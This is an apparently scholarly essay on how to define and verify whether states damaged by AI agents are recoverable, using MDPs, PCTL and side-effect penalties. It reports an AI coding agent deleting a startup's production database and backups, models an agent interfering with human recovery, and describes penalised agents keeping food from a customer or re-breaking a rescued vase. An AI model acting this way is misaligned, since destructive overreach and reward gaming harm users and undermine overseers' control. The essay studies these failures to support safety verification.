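# Which Policy Counts When Asking Whether an AI-Caused State Is Recoverable

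## Why recoverability depends on a policy

A state of the world is recoverable if the world can get from it back to safety. This matters in AI safety because AI agents now delete files, move money and change access rights on their own, and some of what they do will be harmful. Repairable harm is less serious than permanent harm, so a natural safety requirement is that an AI system should not bring about states from which recovery is unlikely. But recovery takes a series of choices, some by people and some perhaps by the agent that did the damage, and the chance of success depends on which choices one assumes.

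Just as recoverability depends on a policy, a claim that something is beyond repair always assumes something about somebody's abilities. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of someone who drops a glass and owns only some glue. The breakage is irreversible for that person, but classical physics is reversible, though reversing something sometimes takes a great deal of work.

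In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that sells software to car rental firms. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a single call to the cloud provider deleted both the live data and the newer backups, which were stored on the same volume. Starting from a three-month-old backup, the company began to rebuild its bookings using payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Whether that state was recoverable depends on whose efforts we count, and on whether we ask what those people could do or what they would do.

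Whether an action is labeled reversible can depend on who is assumed to perform the recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents can call into five classes of reversibility. It rates each call relative to a "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools count. A call qualifies for exact restoration only if the principal can write the old state back without another person's help. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving proposals from an AI system, and 75 matched the draft. Some of the differences came from different assumptions about who can perform the recovery. A review done this way by one person is weak evidence of how often independent raters would disagree, but it shows that the ambiguity occurs in practice.

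Leaving the policy unspecified does more damage where someone wants a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world; a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this work among its priorities. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, one way to write a specification is as a set of limits on the probability of reaching certain states, and a recovery requirement fits that form well. They also suggest a way to include people in the model without predicting their behaviour,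 which is to list a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check the specification against all of them. Doing this already involves deciding whose choices count. If a specification uses the word "recoverable" without settling that question, the verifier can produce a valid proof of a property that the specification's writer did not want.

### States, actions and policies

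The usual world model for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, the possible configurations of the system. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has known probabilities for the next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the present state and the action.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, include an example with four states. The start state has one action, which leads to a second state with two actions, *b* and *c*. Action *b* returns to the start with probability 0.7 and stays in the second state with probability 0.3. Action *c* leads with equal probability to a state called heads or a state called tails, and the system then stays there permanently.

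The model alone does not determine the probability of ever reaching heads. If the choice is always *c*, the probability is one half. If it is always *b*, the coin is never tossed and the probability is zero. Choosing *b* once and *c* from then on also gives one half, but takes longer. The probability of heads is only 0.15 after three steps, whereas always choosing *c* brings it to one half after two. One cannot average over these cases, because the model includes probabilities for what follows a choice but not for the choice itself. The probability of anything that happens over time is therefore defined only once someone has specified how the choices are made.

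A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. Verification researchers also call it a scheduler, strategy or adversary, and the SFM-11:CONNECT Summer School's *Markov decision processes* (2011) lists these terms as synonyms. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the present state.

Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance is left, and what remains is the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy π, *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives its transition probabilities as

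P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In the coin example, a policy that picks *b* and *c* half the time each gives a chain that moves from the second state back to the start with probability 0.35, stays with 0.15, and goes to heads or tails with 0.25 each. A policy with memory induces a chain too, only its states are whole histories. Programs known as model checkers do this arithmetic on far larger models; Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, take the reader of their tutorial from building an MDP to extracting policies from it.

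An AI agent can be modeled as a policy. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a tool-using agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has write access or whether an irreversible call has gone through. Each combination of answers is a state, and each type of tool call is an action. The language model is a history-dependent policy because it sees the whole transcript, and its responses may be random. This model works only if the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next, which Baheri and Wei state as an assumption.

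They also assume that irreversible harm is an absorbing state, meaning that no action leads out of it. That may be right for a wired payment. But the assumption settles recoverability in advance, because every policy fails equally from an absorbing harmful state. The question of whose policy counts matters only when the damage has happened and some actions could still lead out of the harmful state.

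### What counts as recovered

Recovery means returning to the safe set, the set of states that count as recovered. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that explores the ground around a crater and must always be able to return to its safe set. A version without that requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next sample.

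Whoever writes the model has to decide which states belong in the safe set, including whether returning to the state before the agent acted always counts as a recovery. Waghmare and Sufi tested databases in which someone else had added a row after the agent created a table. Dropping the table made the database look exactly as it did before the agent acted, but it also erased the other person's work.

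Recoverability also needs a standard of success, because almost nothing brings a system back with certainty. The recovery threshold is the minimum probability p of reaching the safe set at which a state counts as recoverable. A threshold can come with a deadline or a budget, which can change whether a state qualifies. *Synthesis of Optimal Resilient Control Strategies* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which each attempt at a repair works half the time. The repair succeeds with probability 1 if attempts can continue forever, but with a budget for only two attempts the probability is 3/4, which is below a threshold of 4/5.

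### The way in and the way out

It is easy to confuse the question of which policy led to the state with that of which policy is meant to lead out of it.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, keep them apart. Their robot follows an outbound policy away from a home state. At some moment, the recall time T, the outing ends and a return policy takes over. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if there is some return policy that gets the robot home with probability at least δ, averaged over the places where the recall might find it. Leaving aside their treatment of uncertainty about the model, the condition is:

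there is a π_return such that E[ Pr(reach home from S_T under π_return) ] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the state at the recall time, and the expectation is over the states the outbound policy may have brought the robot to by then. A novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter close to the ground has a safe outbound policy in this sense. After a crash the helicopter cannot recover on its own, so it has no return policy.

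Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety has to be defined for policies and cannot be defined for states or single actions. In one of their examples, two policies share the same first move, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other ends in a trap with probability 1. This example concerns the policy used to reach a state. Under the Markov assumption, once the state is given, the past has no further effect on the transition probabilities. Whether it was acceptable to enter the state therefore depends on the outbound policy, while the state's recoverability depends on the return policy.

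*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes several methods that train a forward policy to do the task and a separate backward policy to get back. One of them, Leave No Trace, switches to the backward policy after 300 steps, or sooner if its estimate of how well the backward policy would do falls below a set level.

Baier and colleagues require that, after an error, the policy already in use reach an operational state within the budget with at least the threshold probability. No second policy takes over. They call the policy's continuation, given everything that has happened so far, the residual scheduler. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, by contrast, holds whenever a good return policy exists, even if nobody ever runs it.

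The difference hardly matters to an engineer who controls the whole system, because the engineer can install a good return policy once it is found. It matters a good deal when the damage comes from an AI agent that is still running after the recall time. Even if people take charge of the recovery, the agent can help, stay out of the way or interfere, so the policy that led into the state may also be part of the policy that leads out.

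### The backup example

A small invented case is enough to compare the possibilities. The case starts after an AI agent has damaged a data service, so it does not include the policy that caused the damage. A person moves first and can restore a backup, ask the agent to repair the service, or wait. If the person waits, the data are lost. Otherwise, the agent moves second.

| Situation | Who chooses | Choice | Service safe | Data lost |
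|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service damaged | Person | Restore | the agent chooses next | |
| Service damaged | Person | Ask | the agent chooses next | |
| Service damaged | Person | Wait | 0 | 1 |
| After Restore | Agent | Stand aside | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After Restore | Agent | Interfere | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After Ask | Agent | Repair | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After Ask | Agent | Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

The safe set contains one state, "service safe". That state and "data lost" are both absorbing, and every run ends in one of them after at most two choices, so no deadline is needed. The recovery threshold is 0.85.

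A policy for this MDP must specify what the person does, what the agent does after Restore, and what the agent does after Ask. There are twelve deterministic policies. The MDP does not distinguish the person's choices from the agent's. Separating them requires a stochastic game, which generalises the MDP to several players, as *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) explains.

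If the agent is off, it stands aside after Restore and does nothing after Ask. The person's three moves do not include switching it off, so this case applies only when the agent was already off. The set-up also includes a prediction of what the person would do, rather than the best they could do: Restore with probability 0.2, Ask with probability 0.7 and Wait with probability 0.1. The table lists what a running agent can do, but what it will do depends on its own policy, which is a separate fact.

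Whether the damaged service is recoverable can be read in four ways, depending on which policies are considered from the damaged state onward. On the some-policy reading, the state is recoverable if at least one policy, covering both the person's and the agent's choices, reaches the safe set with probability at least 0.85. The every-policy reading requires all such policies to meet that threshold, including those in which the person waits or the agent interferes. Own-policy recoverability requires the threshold to be met while the agent continues to follow its actual policy. Human-policy recoverability requires a policy carried out by people to meet the threshold, under a stated assumption about what the agent does in the meantime.

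## What a probabilistic temporal formula says about policies

Before a verifier can check whether a state is recoverable, whoever writes the specification has to express "recoverable" as a formula. For models with probabilities, the usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced. A PCTL formula can refer to states, times and probabilities, but it has no symbol for a policy. Its truth on an MDP still depends on policies, so a convention has to specify which ones count.

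PCTL has state formulas and path formulas. A state formula is true or false at a state. The simplest is a label such as "safe", and larger ones are built with ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). A path formula is true or false of a whole run. F safe means that the run reaches a safe state at some point, G safe that it stays safe throughout, and X safe that its next state is safe. The probability operator P turns a path formula into a state formula by putting a bound on its probability. In a Markov chain, P≥0.85[F safe] is true at a state if runs from that state reach a safe state with probability at least 0.85.

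### Every policy and some policy

On an MDP, the standard convention is to require the bound of all policies at once. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the manual for the PRISM model checker, gives the condition as "for all possible policies/strategies". Writing Pr_s^π for the probability from state s under policy π:

s satisfies P≥p[F safe] if and only if Pr_s^π(F safe) ≥ p for every policy π

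This is every-policy recoverability. Under this convention, a formula and its counterpart with the opposite bound can both be false. In the coin example, P≥0.3[F heads] is false at the start because always picking *b* never reaches heads. P<0.3[F heads] is also false because always picking *c* reaches heads half the time. In a Markov chain, exactly one of these formulas would be true.

That gap is what makes it possible to express "some policy". P<p[F safe] is true if every policy falls short of p. If it is false, at least one policy does not fall short:

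s satisfies ¬P<p[F safe] if and only if Pr_s^π(F safe) ≥ p for some policy π

*Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) defines the operator this way, writing it as ∃P and the ordinary operator as ∀P to show the quantifier over policies. Without that notation, it is easy to replace ¬P<p with P≥p by mistake. The replacement is valid on a Markov chain, but on an MDP it changes "some policy would recover" to "every policy recovers".

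A model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy gives, Pmin and Pmax, and compares them with p. It does not try the policies one by one, since there are usually infinitely many. PRISM can also return a policy that achieves either value. The last column of the table applies each formula to the coin, with "heads" in place of "safe" and p = 0.3. For the coin, Pmin is 0 and Pmax is 0.5.

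| Formula | Meaning | Test | Coin, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P≥p[F safe] | every policy reaches p | Pmin ≥ p | false |
| ¬P<p[F safe] | some policy reaches p | Pmax ≥ p | true |
| P<p[F safe] | every policy falls short of p | Pmax < p | false |
| ¬P≥p[F safe] | some policy falls short of p | Pmin < p | true |

The test for "some policy" works only if a policy attains the maximum. Otherwise, policies might come arbitrarily close to p without any of them reaching it. Ummels and Baier state that, for path formulas of this kind, some policy attains the maximum and another attains the minimum.

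Deadlines and budgets can be added to the formula without changing how P works. For example, F≤7 safe is true of a run that reaches the safe set within seven steps. Ummels and Baier also ask for the smallest budget that meets a given probability, such as the least energy with which a service platform completes all its tasks with probability above 0.98, even in the worst case. These queries again have a best-policy and a worst-policy version, and the budget needed for a repair can be much larger under the worst policy.

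Separating a person's choices from the agent's takes a logic for stochastic games, whose operators name a coalition of players.

### When one probability operator sits inside another

Recoverability at a single moment is often not enough. A specification for an agent that works for months might require that the world stay recoverable throughout. In PCTL the natural way to write this is:

P≥1[G ¬P<p[F safe]]

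The inner part, ¬P<p[F safe], is true at a state if some policy would reach a safe state from there with probability at least p. The outer part requires that, with probability 1, every state along the run has this property.

A model checker evaluates a nested formula from the inside out. It first labels all the states where the inner formula is true, then checks whether every policy keeps the run among the labeled states. This second step uses only the labels, not the policies that made the inner formula true. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) explain in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* that model checking associates each probability operator with its own policy.

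A two-state example shows what this permits. In the working state, the agent can either keep working, which leaves it there, or return, which moves it permanently to the safe state. Both actions always succeed. The inner formula is true in the working state because the policy of returning immediately succeeds with probability 1, and it is trivially true in the safe state. Both states therefore have the label, so "always recoverable" is true whatever the agent does. It is true even if the agent works forever and returns with probability 0, because at every step there is a policy that would return, even though the agent never follows it.

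Synthesis means finding one policy whose induced Markov chain satisfies the whole formula. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, stress that a single policy then applies throughout the formula, unlike in much of model checking. The induced chain has no choices left, so the inner operator cannot switch to a better policy. On a chain, ¬P<p is equivalent to P≥p, so the requirement becomes P≥1[G P≥p[F safe]]. "Work for ever" now fails in the first state, while "return immediately" passes. The residual scheduler of Baier and colleagues, from the previous section, is also a single-policy idea.

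In the loop as it stands, both conventions allow a good outcome. They come apart completely if the specification also requires the agent never to stop working:

¬P<1[G (working ∧ ¬P<p[F safe])]

A model checker reports that this formula is true because each operator can use a different policy. The outer operator requires some policy that stays in the working state, such as "work for ever", and the inner operator requires some policy that returns, such as "return immediately". In synthesis, a single policy must satisfy both operators. No policy can do this for any p above zero, because it would have to stay for ever and also have a chance of leaving. A developer would therefore be wrong to take the model checker's answer as a guarantee that such an agent could be built.

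The single-policy version is also stricter than its threshold suggests. Suppose a policy has finite memory, so that its induced chain has finitely many states, and the chance of ever reaching safety from each state is at least p > 0. Then for some n, every state has a chance of at least p/2 of reaching safety within n steps. The chance of failing through k consecutive stretches of n steps is at most (1 − p/2)^k, which tends to zero as k grows, so the policy reaches safety with probability 1. Lévy's zero–one law extends this result to policies with unlimited memory. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 therefore admit exactly the same policies, all of which return with certainty, while the other convention allows an agent that never returns.

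The nested formula is false in the backup example under both conventions, because every policy leads to "data lost" with some probability and nothing leads out of that state. The formula is more useful for systems that can enter damaged states repeatedly and recover each time. The unnested operators are enough for a single damaged state.

### What it costs to find a single policy

Model checking PCTL on MDPs is decidable, meaning an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer. Synthesis is harder because a choice that satisfies one part of the formula can make another part false.

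How hard a formula is to satisfy depends on which policies count. In the loop, a policy that has no memory and never randomises can only return immediately or never return. The formula P≥1[X working] ∧ P≥1[F safe] requires the agent to work for one more step and still come back, which only a policy with memory can do. The formula P>0[X working] ∧ P>0[X safe] requires a random first move. It is adapted from a small example in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006). Returning with probability exactly one half requires both memory and randomness, as *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) shows on the same kind of loop. Without memory, any positive chance of returning is repeated at each step, so the agent eventually returns with probability one. A policy that tosses a fair coin once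 and then sticks to the result returns with probability one half.

For policies with neither memory nor randomness, synthesis is NP-complete. A candidate policy is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For memoryless policies that randomise, the 2006 paper gives an upper bound of polynomial space. Bordais and colleagues traced that claim to its source and found a proof of only a weaker bound, exponential time.

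The problem becomes undecidable when policies can use memory. Brázdil and colleagues prove this by having policies simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose behaviour no algorithm can predict in general. In their MDP, the policy can take a certain branch as many times as it likes, and the number of times represents the value of a counter. That number also appears in the binary digits of a probability. The formula requires the probability of a certain event to be exactly 5/8, which happens only if the next counter value follows correctly from the present one. A policy that satisfies the formula therefore encodes an infinite computation of the machine, so an algorithm that could decide whether such a policy exists could also decide whether such a computation exists. The proof covers both deterministic and randomised policies, because another part of the formula rules out random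 moves. According to a footnote in both the conference and full versions, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 5/8.

Restricting policies to finite memory does not make the problem decidable. A program can list these policies and test each in turn, so it will eventually find one that works if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and no algorithm can avoid this in every case.

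Ohlmann and colleagues (2025) are inconsistent about whether PCTL synthesis with history-dependent policies is undecidable. They call it undecidable in their introduction, but their table of results lists it as "Unknown", and the accompanying text attributes the undecidability proofs to slightly richer logics. The introduction is right. The 2006 theorem uses only F and G with ordinary probability bounds, apart from an exact probability, which is easy to express in the 2025 paper's grammar: F c has probability exactly 5/8 if P≥5/8[F c] and P≥3/8[G ¬c] are both true. Bordais and colleagues also list the general problem as undecidable. According to Ohlmann and colleagues, the problem remains open for the "safe" fragment of PCTL, which leaves out F. The 2006 proof does not settle that case because it depends on F.

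Synthesis is undecidable in general but decidable in some useful special cases, including the qualitative fragment, where every threshold is 0 or 1. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera (2008) show in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes with Qualitative Branching* that synthesis for this fragment is EXPTIME-complete. The running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only polynomially with the size of the MDP, which helps because specifications are usually short and models large.

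Policies for this fragment can still need unlimited memory. In the 2008 paper's example, a controller repeatedly chooses between two branches. Each branch leads with probability 3/4 to a state of its own and with probability 1/4 to a shared state. One branch's own state lacks the label b, the other's lacks the label a, and all other states have both. The formula requires that whenever a is true there is a positive chance that it stays true for ever, and the same for b. A policy that always takes the same branch eventually reaches a state that lacks one of the labels, so that label has no chance of staying true for ever. Brázdil and colleagues instead use a controller that keeps to one branch and maintains a counter, which goes up at the branch's own state and down at the shared state. When the counter reaches zero, the controller switches branches and restarts the counter at one. Since the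 counter is three times as likely to go up as down, the chance of never switching again is 2/3 after each switch. This gives each label the required chance of staying true and so satisfies the formula, which no policy with finite memory can do. The paper shows that a single counter is enough for every qualitative formula that some policy can satisfy.

"Always recoverable" belongs to this easier fragment, even with a threshold of 0.85. Under a single policy, any positive threshold has the same effect as a threshold of 1, so a specifier can write P≥1[G P≥1[F safe]] instead. The undecidability result matters once a specification adds other intermediate thresholds.

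The probability threshold matters again when there is a deadline. Bordais and colleagues study formulas that must hold at every moment but concern only a fixed number of steps ahead. One example requires that, at every moment, the probability of reaching a good state within five steps is at least 0.95. In the loop, an agent that returns at each step with probability r meets this requirement if 1 − (1 − r)^5 ≥ 0.95, so r must be at least about 0.451. An agent that works for four steps and then returns meets it with certainty. Their algorithm decides whether any deterministic policy with memory satisfies a given formula, in at most doubly exponential time. If policies may also randomise, the problem is undecidable for their logic, which can compare the probabilities of different events as well as bound them. For the simplest formulas in that logic, including the five-step example, a program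 can confirm that no policy works but cannot always confirm that one does.

Ohlmann and colleagues instead keep intermediate thresholds and nesting but restrict what the formula can express. In their fragment, Continuing PCTL, a path formula has the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), meaning that Φ₁ holds either forever or up to and including a moment when Φ₂ also holds. They add information to the states of the MDP so that satisfying the whole formula reduces to satisfying linear inequalities at each step. Their algorithm then repeatedly raises lower bounds on the probabilities. It finds a policy that satisfies the formula, provided that some policy would still satisfy it with all its thresholds raised slightly.

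The fragment has no F because a violation has to show up in finite time, and an agent that has not returned yet might still do so. It therefore cannot express recovery without a deadline. A modeller can instead express recovery with a deadline by adding a clock to the state and a label "late" for a missed deadline. P≥0.9[G P≥0.85[G ¬late]] then requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the chance of never being late stays at 0.85 or above for the whole run. The outer threshold has to be below 1 if the policy may ever miss a deadline, because the inner probability is zero at a late state.

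### Naming the policies

PCTL cannot refer to the same policy in two places while referring to a different one in a third, and it cannot compare two probabilities directly. Both limits matter for recovery. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbors, and tokens that meet merge into one. A stable state has a single token. From any starting state, every policy for choosing which process moves next reaches a stable state with probability 1, so the protocol passes the strictest recovery test. A faulty version, in which one process never passes its token on and ends up holding the only token forever, also passes. A formula that compares the processes' probabilities of holding the token infinitely often distinguishes the two versions.

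Logics for comparing policies give each policy a variable. Two appeared independently in 2020. Ábrahám and colleagues extended HyperPCTL to MDPs, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic). PHL formulas begin by quantifying over policies, with "for all" or "there is", and attach a policy's variable to each label. In one example, a car may enter the opposite lane. The formula is true if there are two policies that differ only in whether the car does so when another is approaching, and an accident is more likely under one than the other.

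The same method can express whether a running agent makes recovery harder than an agent that is off. In the style of PHL:

∀σ ∀σ′. (same(σ, σ′) ∧ off(σ′)) → P(F safe_σ) ≥ P(F safe_σ′)

Here same(σ, σ′) means that the person makes the same choice under both policies, and off(σ′) means that the agent behaves under σ′ as if it were off. The formula is true if, whatever the person chooses, a running agent leaves at least as good a chance of recovery as an agent that is off. It is false in the backup example. If the person chooses Restore under both policies and the agent interferes under σ, the probability of recovery is 0.6 under σ and 0.9 under σ′. Asking for a repair does not make the formula false, since an agent that is off never carries one out.

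Checking formulas in either logic is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the policies have no memory and do not randomise, and for HyperPCTL formulas with a single policy quantifier it is then NP-complete or coNP-complete, depending on the quantifier. Dimitrova and colleagues allow policies with memory and use two approximate methods, one to prove "for all" formulas and one to refute them. To prove a formula, they check it for one combined policy that sees more than the separate policies could. If the formula holds for the combined policy, it also holds for the separate ones. To refute a formula, they search for a counterexample among policies of limited size.

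Gerlach and colleagues instead restrict the formulas to comparisons between sums of probabilities, many of which can be checked in polynomial time. They also show that requiring a single policy makes some problems harder. Suppose we ask whether the probabilities of reaching several target sets from one starting state can all be equal. This can be decided in polynomial time if each target may have its own policy, but it is PSPACE-hard if one policy has to serve all of them, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm very unlikely. The restricted formulas can't include side conditions such as "same", so the formula about the running agent isn't one of them. The backup example has only twelve deterministic policies, though, so it can be checked by hand.

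## Recoverable if some policy would recover

Some-policy recoverability is the most permissive of the four readings, since it requires only that a way back exist. It assigns each state s the value Pmax(s), the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching the safe set from s.

In the backup example, we find the value by working backwards. After Restore, the agent does best by standing aside, which gives 0.9. After Ask, it does best by repairing the service, which gives 0.99. Waiting gives zero. The largest value is 0.99, so the damaged service is recoverable at the threshold of 0.85. The policy that achieves this value is to ask the agent for a repair, which the agent then carries out.

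### What a failure proves

This reading is most informative when a state fails it. If no policy reaches 0.85, then neither the agent's actual policy nor anything people could do by themselves reaches it, because the maximum covers all of these. A developer can then conclude, without working out what the agent will do, that the state has to be prevented because planning to repair it is pointless.

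The result also holds despite some kinds of modelling error. Adding an action to the model cannot lower the maximum, so a modeller who doubts that a repair is possible can include it anyway, and if the state still counts as unrecoverable, the doubt didn't matter. The dangerous mistake is leaving out a repair that is possible. A model of PocketOS's position in which a recent backup was the only remedy would have given a value of zero, yet the company found other records to rebuild from.

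Computing the maximum also takes little computation when the model is known. One method, value iteration, starts by giving each safe state the value 1 and every other state 0. It repeatedly replaces the value of each state outside the safe set with the average value of the next state under the best available action. In the backup example, the first round gives 0.9 for the state after Restore and 0.99 for the state after Ask, and the second gives 0.99 for the damaged service. In a model with loops, the values rise towards the maximum, and linear programming can find it directly.

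If every action has a single certain outcome, the calculation reduces to growing a set of states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* does this for its rover with a "returnability operator":

R^ret(S, S̄) = S̄ ∪ {s ∈ S : some action at s leads into S̄}

Here S̄ is the set the rover must be able to get back to, and S is the set of states it may pass through on the way. Applying the operator once adds the states that can reach S̄ in one step. Applying it again adds those that need two steps, and so on until nothing changes. The limit contains every state with a return route, however long, that stays inside S. This is stricter than Pmax, under which a route through a dangerous state would count as long as it ended in a safe one. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) reuses the operator in a method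 that learns about the safety of a state only when another algorithm proposes to visit it.

### When the map is uncertain

The rover in that work knows where each move leads. Moldovan and Abbeel drop this assumption. Their robot has a belief β, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs, and their full safety condition averages over the belief as well as over chance:

there is a π_return such that E_β E[ Pr(reach home from S_T under π_return) ] ≥ δ

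S_T is again the state at the recall time. In most of their work, the recall has a fixed probability of coming at each step, so the robot has to be ready to go home at any moment.

The order of "there is" and the average makes a large difference, which Moldovan and Abbeel show with two maps. The robot considers moving from its start S to a place B. On one map the way back from B is through U, on the other it is through L, and the robot thinks the maps equally likely. A return policy exists on each map, so the probability that some return policy exists is 1. But the robot has to pick one without knowing which map is right. If it can't take back a wrong turn, every return policy gets it home with probability one half:

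max_π E_β[Pr^π(home)] = 1/2, but E_β[max_π Pr^π(home)] = 1

The second expression lets the return policy depend on facts the robot doesn't know. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require one return policy for all the maps. Verification researchers study the same requirement in multi-environment MDPs. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) looks for a single strategy with guarantees in each of two environments, for an agent that doesn't know which one it is in. The agent may be able to learn which environment it is in by acting. In an example from *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), the agent reaches its target with certainty only if it first takes actions that reveal the environment.

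Averaging the maps into one MDP can overstate the chance of recovery. Suppose the only road home is equally likely to be open or permanently closed, so a robot's true chance of getting home is one half. In the averaged MDP, each attempt to use the road succeeds with probability one half, independently of earlier attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets home with certainty. Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point with a different example.

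They also prove that uncertainty makes the safety condition NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case quickly. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". In the corresponding MDP, the robot must pass through one of three states for each clause to get home, and it can leave such a state only if the variable or negation attached to it is true. The belief makes all assignments equally likely, so the robot has some chance of getting home exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause. Strictly, the proof shows that it is hard to tell whether a particular outing is safe, not that it is hard to find a safe policy, since a robot that never leaves home is always safe. The difficulty disappears when there is a single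 known map.

Moldovan and Abbeel get around the hardness with a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use the averaged MDP but charge each action a penalty for uncertainty:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. They prove that the return value computed with this penalty is never higher than the true average. On the uncertain road, a penalty of 0.5 per attempt lowers the computed value from 1 to 0, while the true average is 0.5. Half the penalty would have given exactly 0.5, and the penalty was also about twice as large as necessary in their experiments. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy under the penalty, then the best exploration policy among those from which this return policy works well enough.

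They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in one, and an explorer that applied the constraint to the averaged map did just as badly at δ = 0.98. At the same level, the penalised method reduced uncertainty in the height map by 7,680 on their entropy measure, compared with 3,214 for unconstrained exploration. At δ = 0.70, it reduced uncertainty by 35,975. Planning a step took about 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for unconstrained exploration.

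These results are good evidence for the some-policy reading in its original setting, where an engineer controls every choice made during recovery.

### What the agent changed

None of this distinguishes harm that an AI system caused from harm that would have happened anyway. A service may be beyond repair because a disk failed before anyone started the agent. Calling a loss of recoverability "AI-caused" requires comparing the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had behaved differently.

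Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split this comparison into two parts. One is the baseline state s′, which stands for what would have happened otherwise. The other is a measure of how far the present state s deviates from it. The agent's reward is then its reward for the task minus a multiple of the deviation. Their measures start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

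R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor that gives slower routes less weight. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy, so it equals Pmax when y is the only safe state. In these models, the agent makes all the choices and any people are part of the environment, so "some policy" means some policy of the agent's.

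The simplest measure is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state x and averaging the losses:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty rises with the number of states the agent puts out of reach. In one test environment, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it to the right or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner. The agent can't fully undo either move, but a box in a corner stays there for good. Agents penalized using the simple measure took the shorter route, while those penalized using relative reachability pushed the box to the right.

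Attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces states with goals:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

𝓡 is a set of auxiliary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the reward of type r that the agent would collect from s under its best policy for r. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The auxiliary rewards needn't be related to what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the 2019 paper as a chapter, reports that randomly generated auxiliary rewards also produced cautious and effective behaviour in small gridworlds.

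The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for any irreversible change, whoever caused it. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi environment, a dish moves along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

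A second candidate is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to stop the customer from eating, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But in another environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

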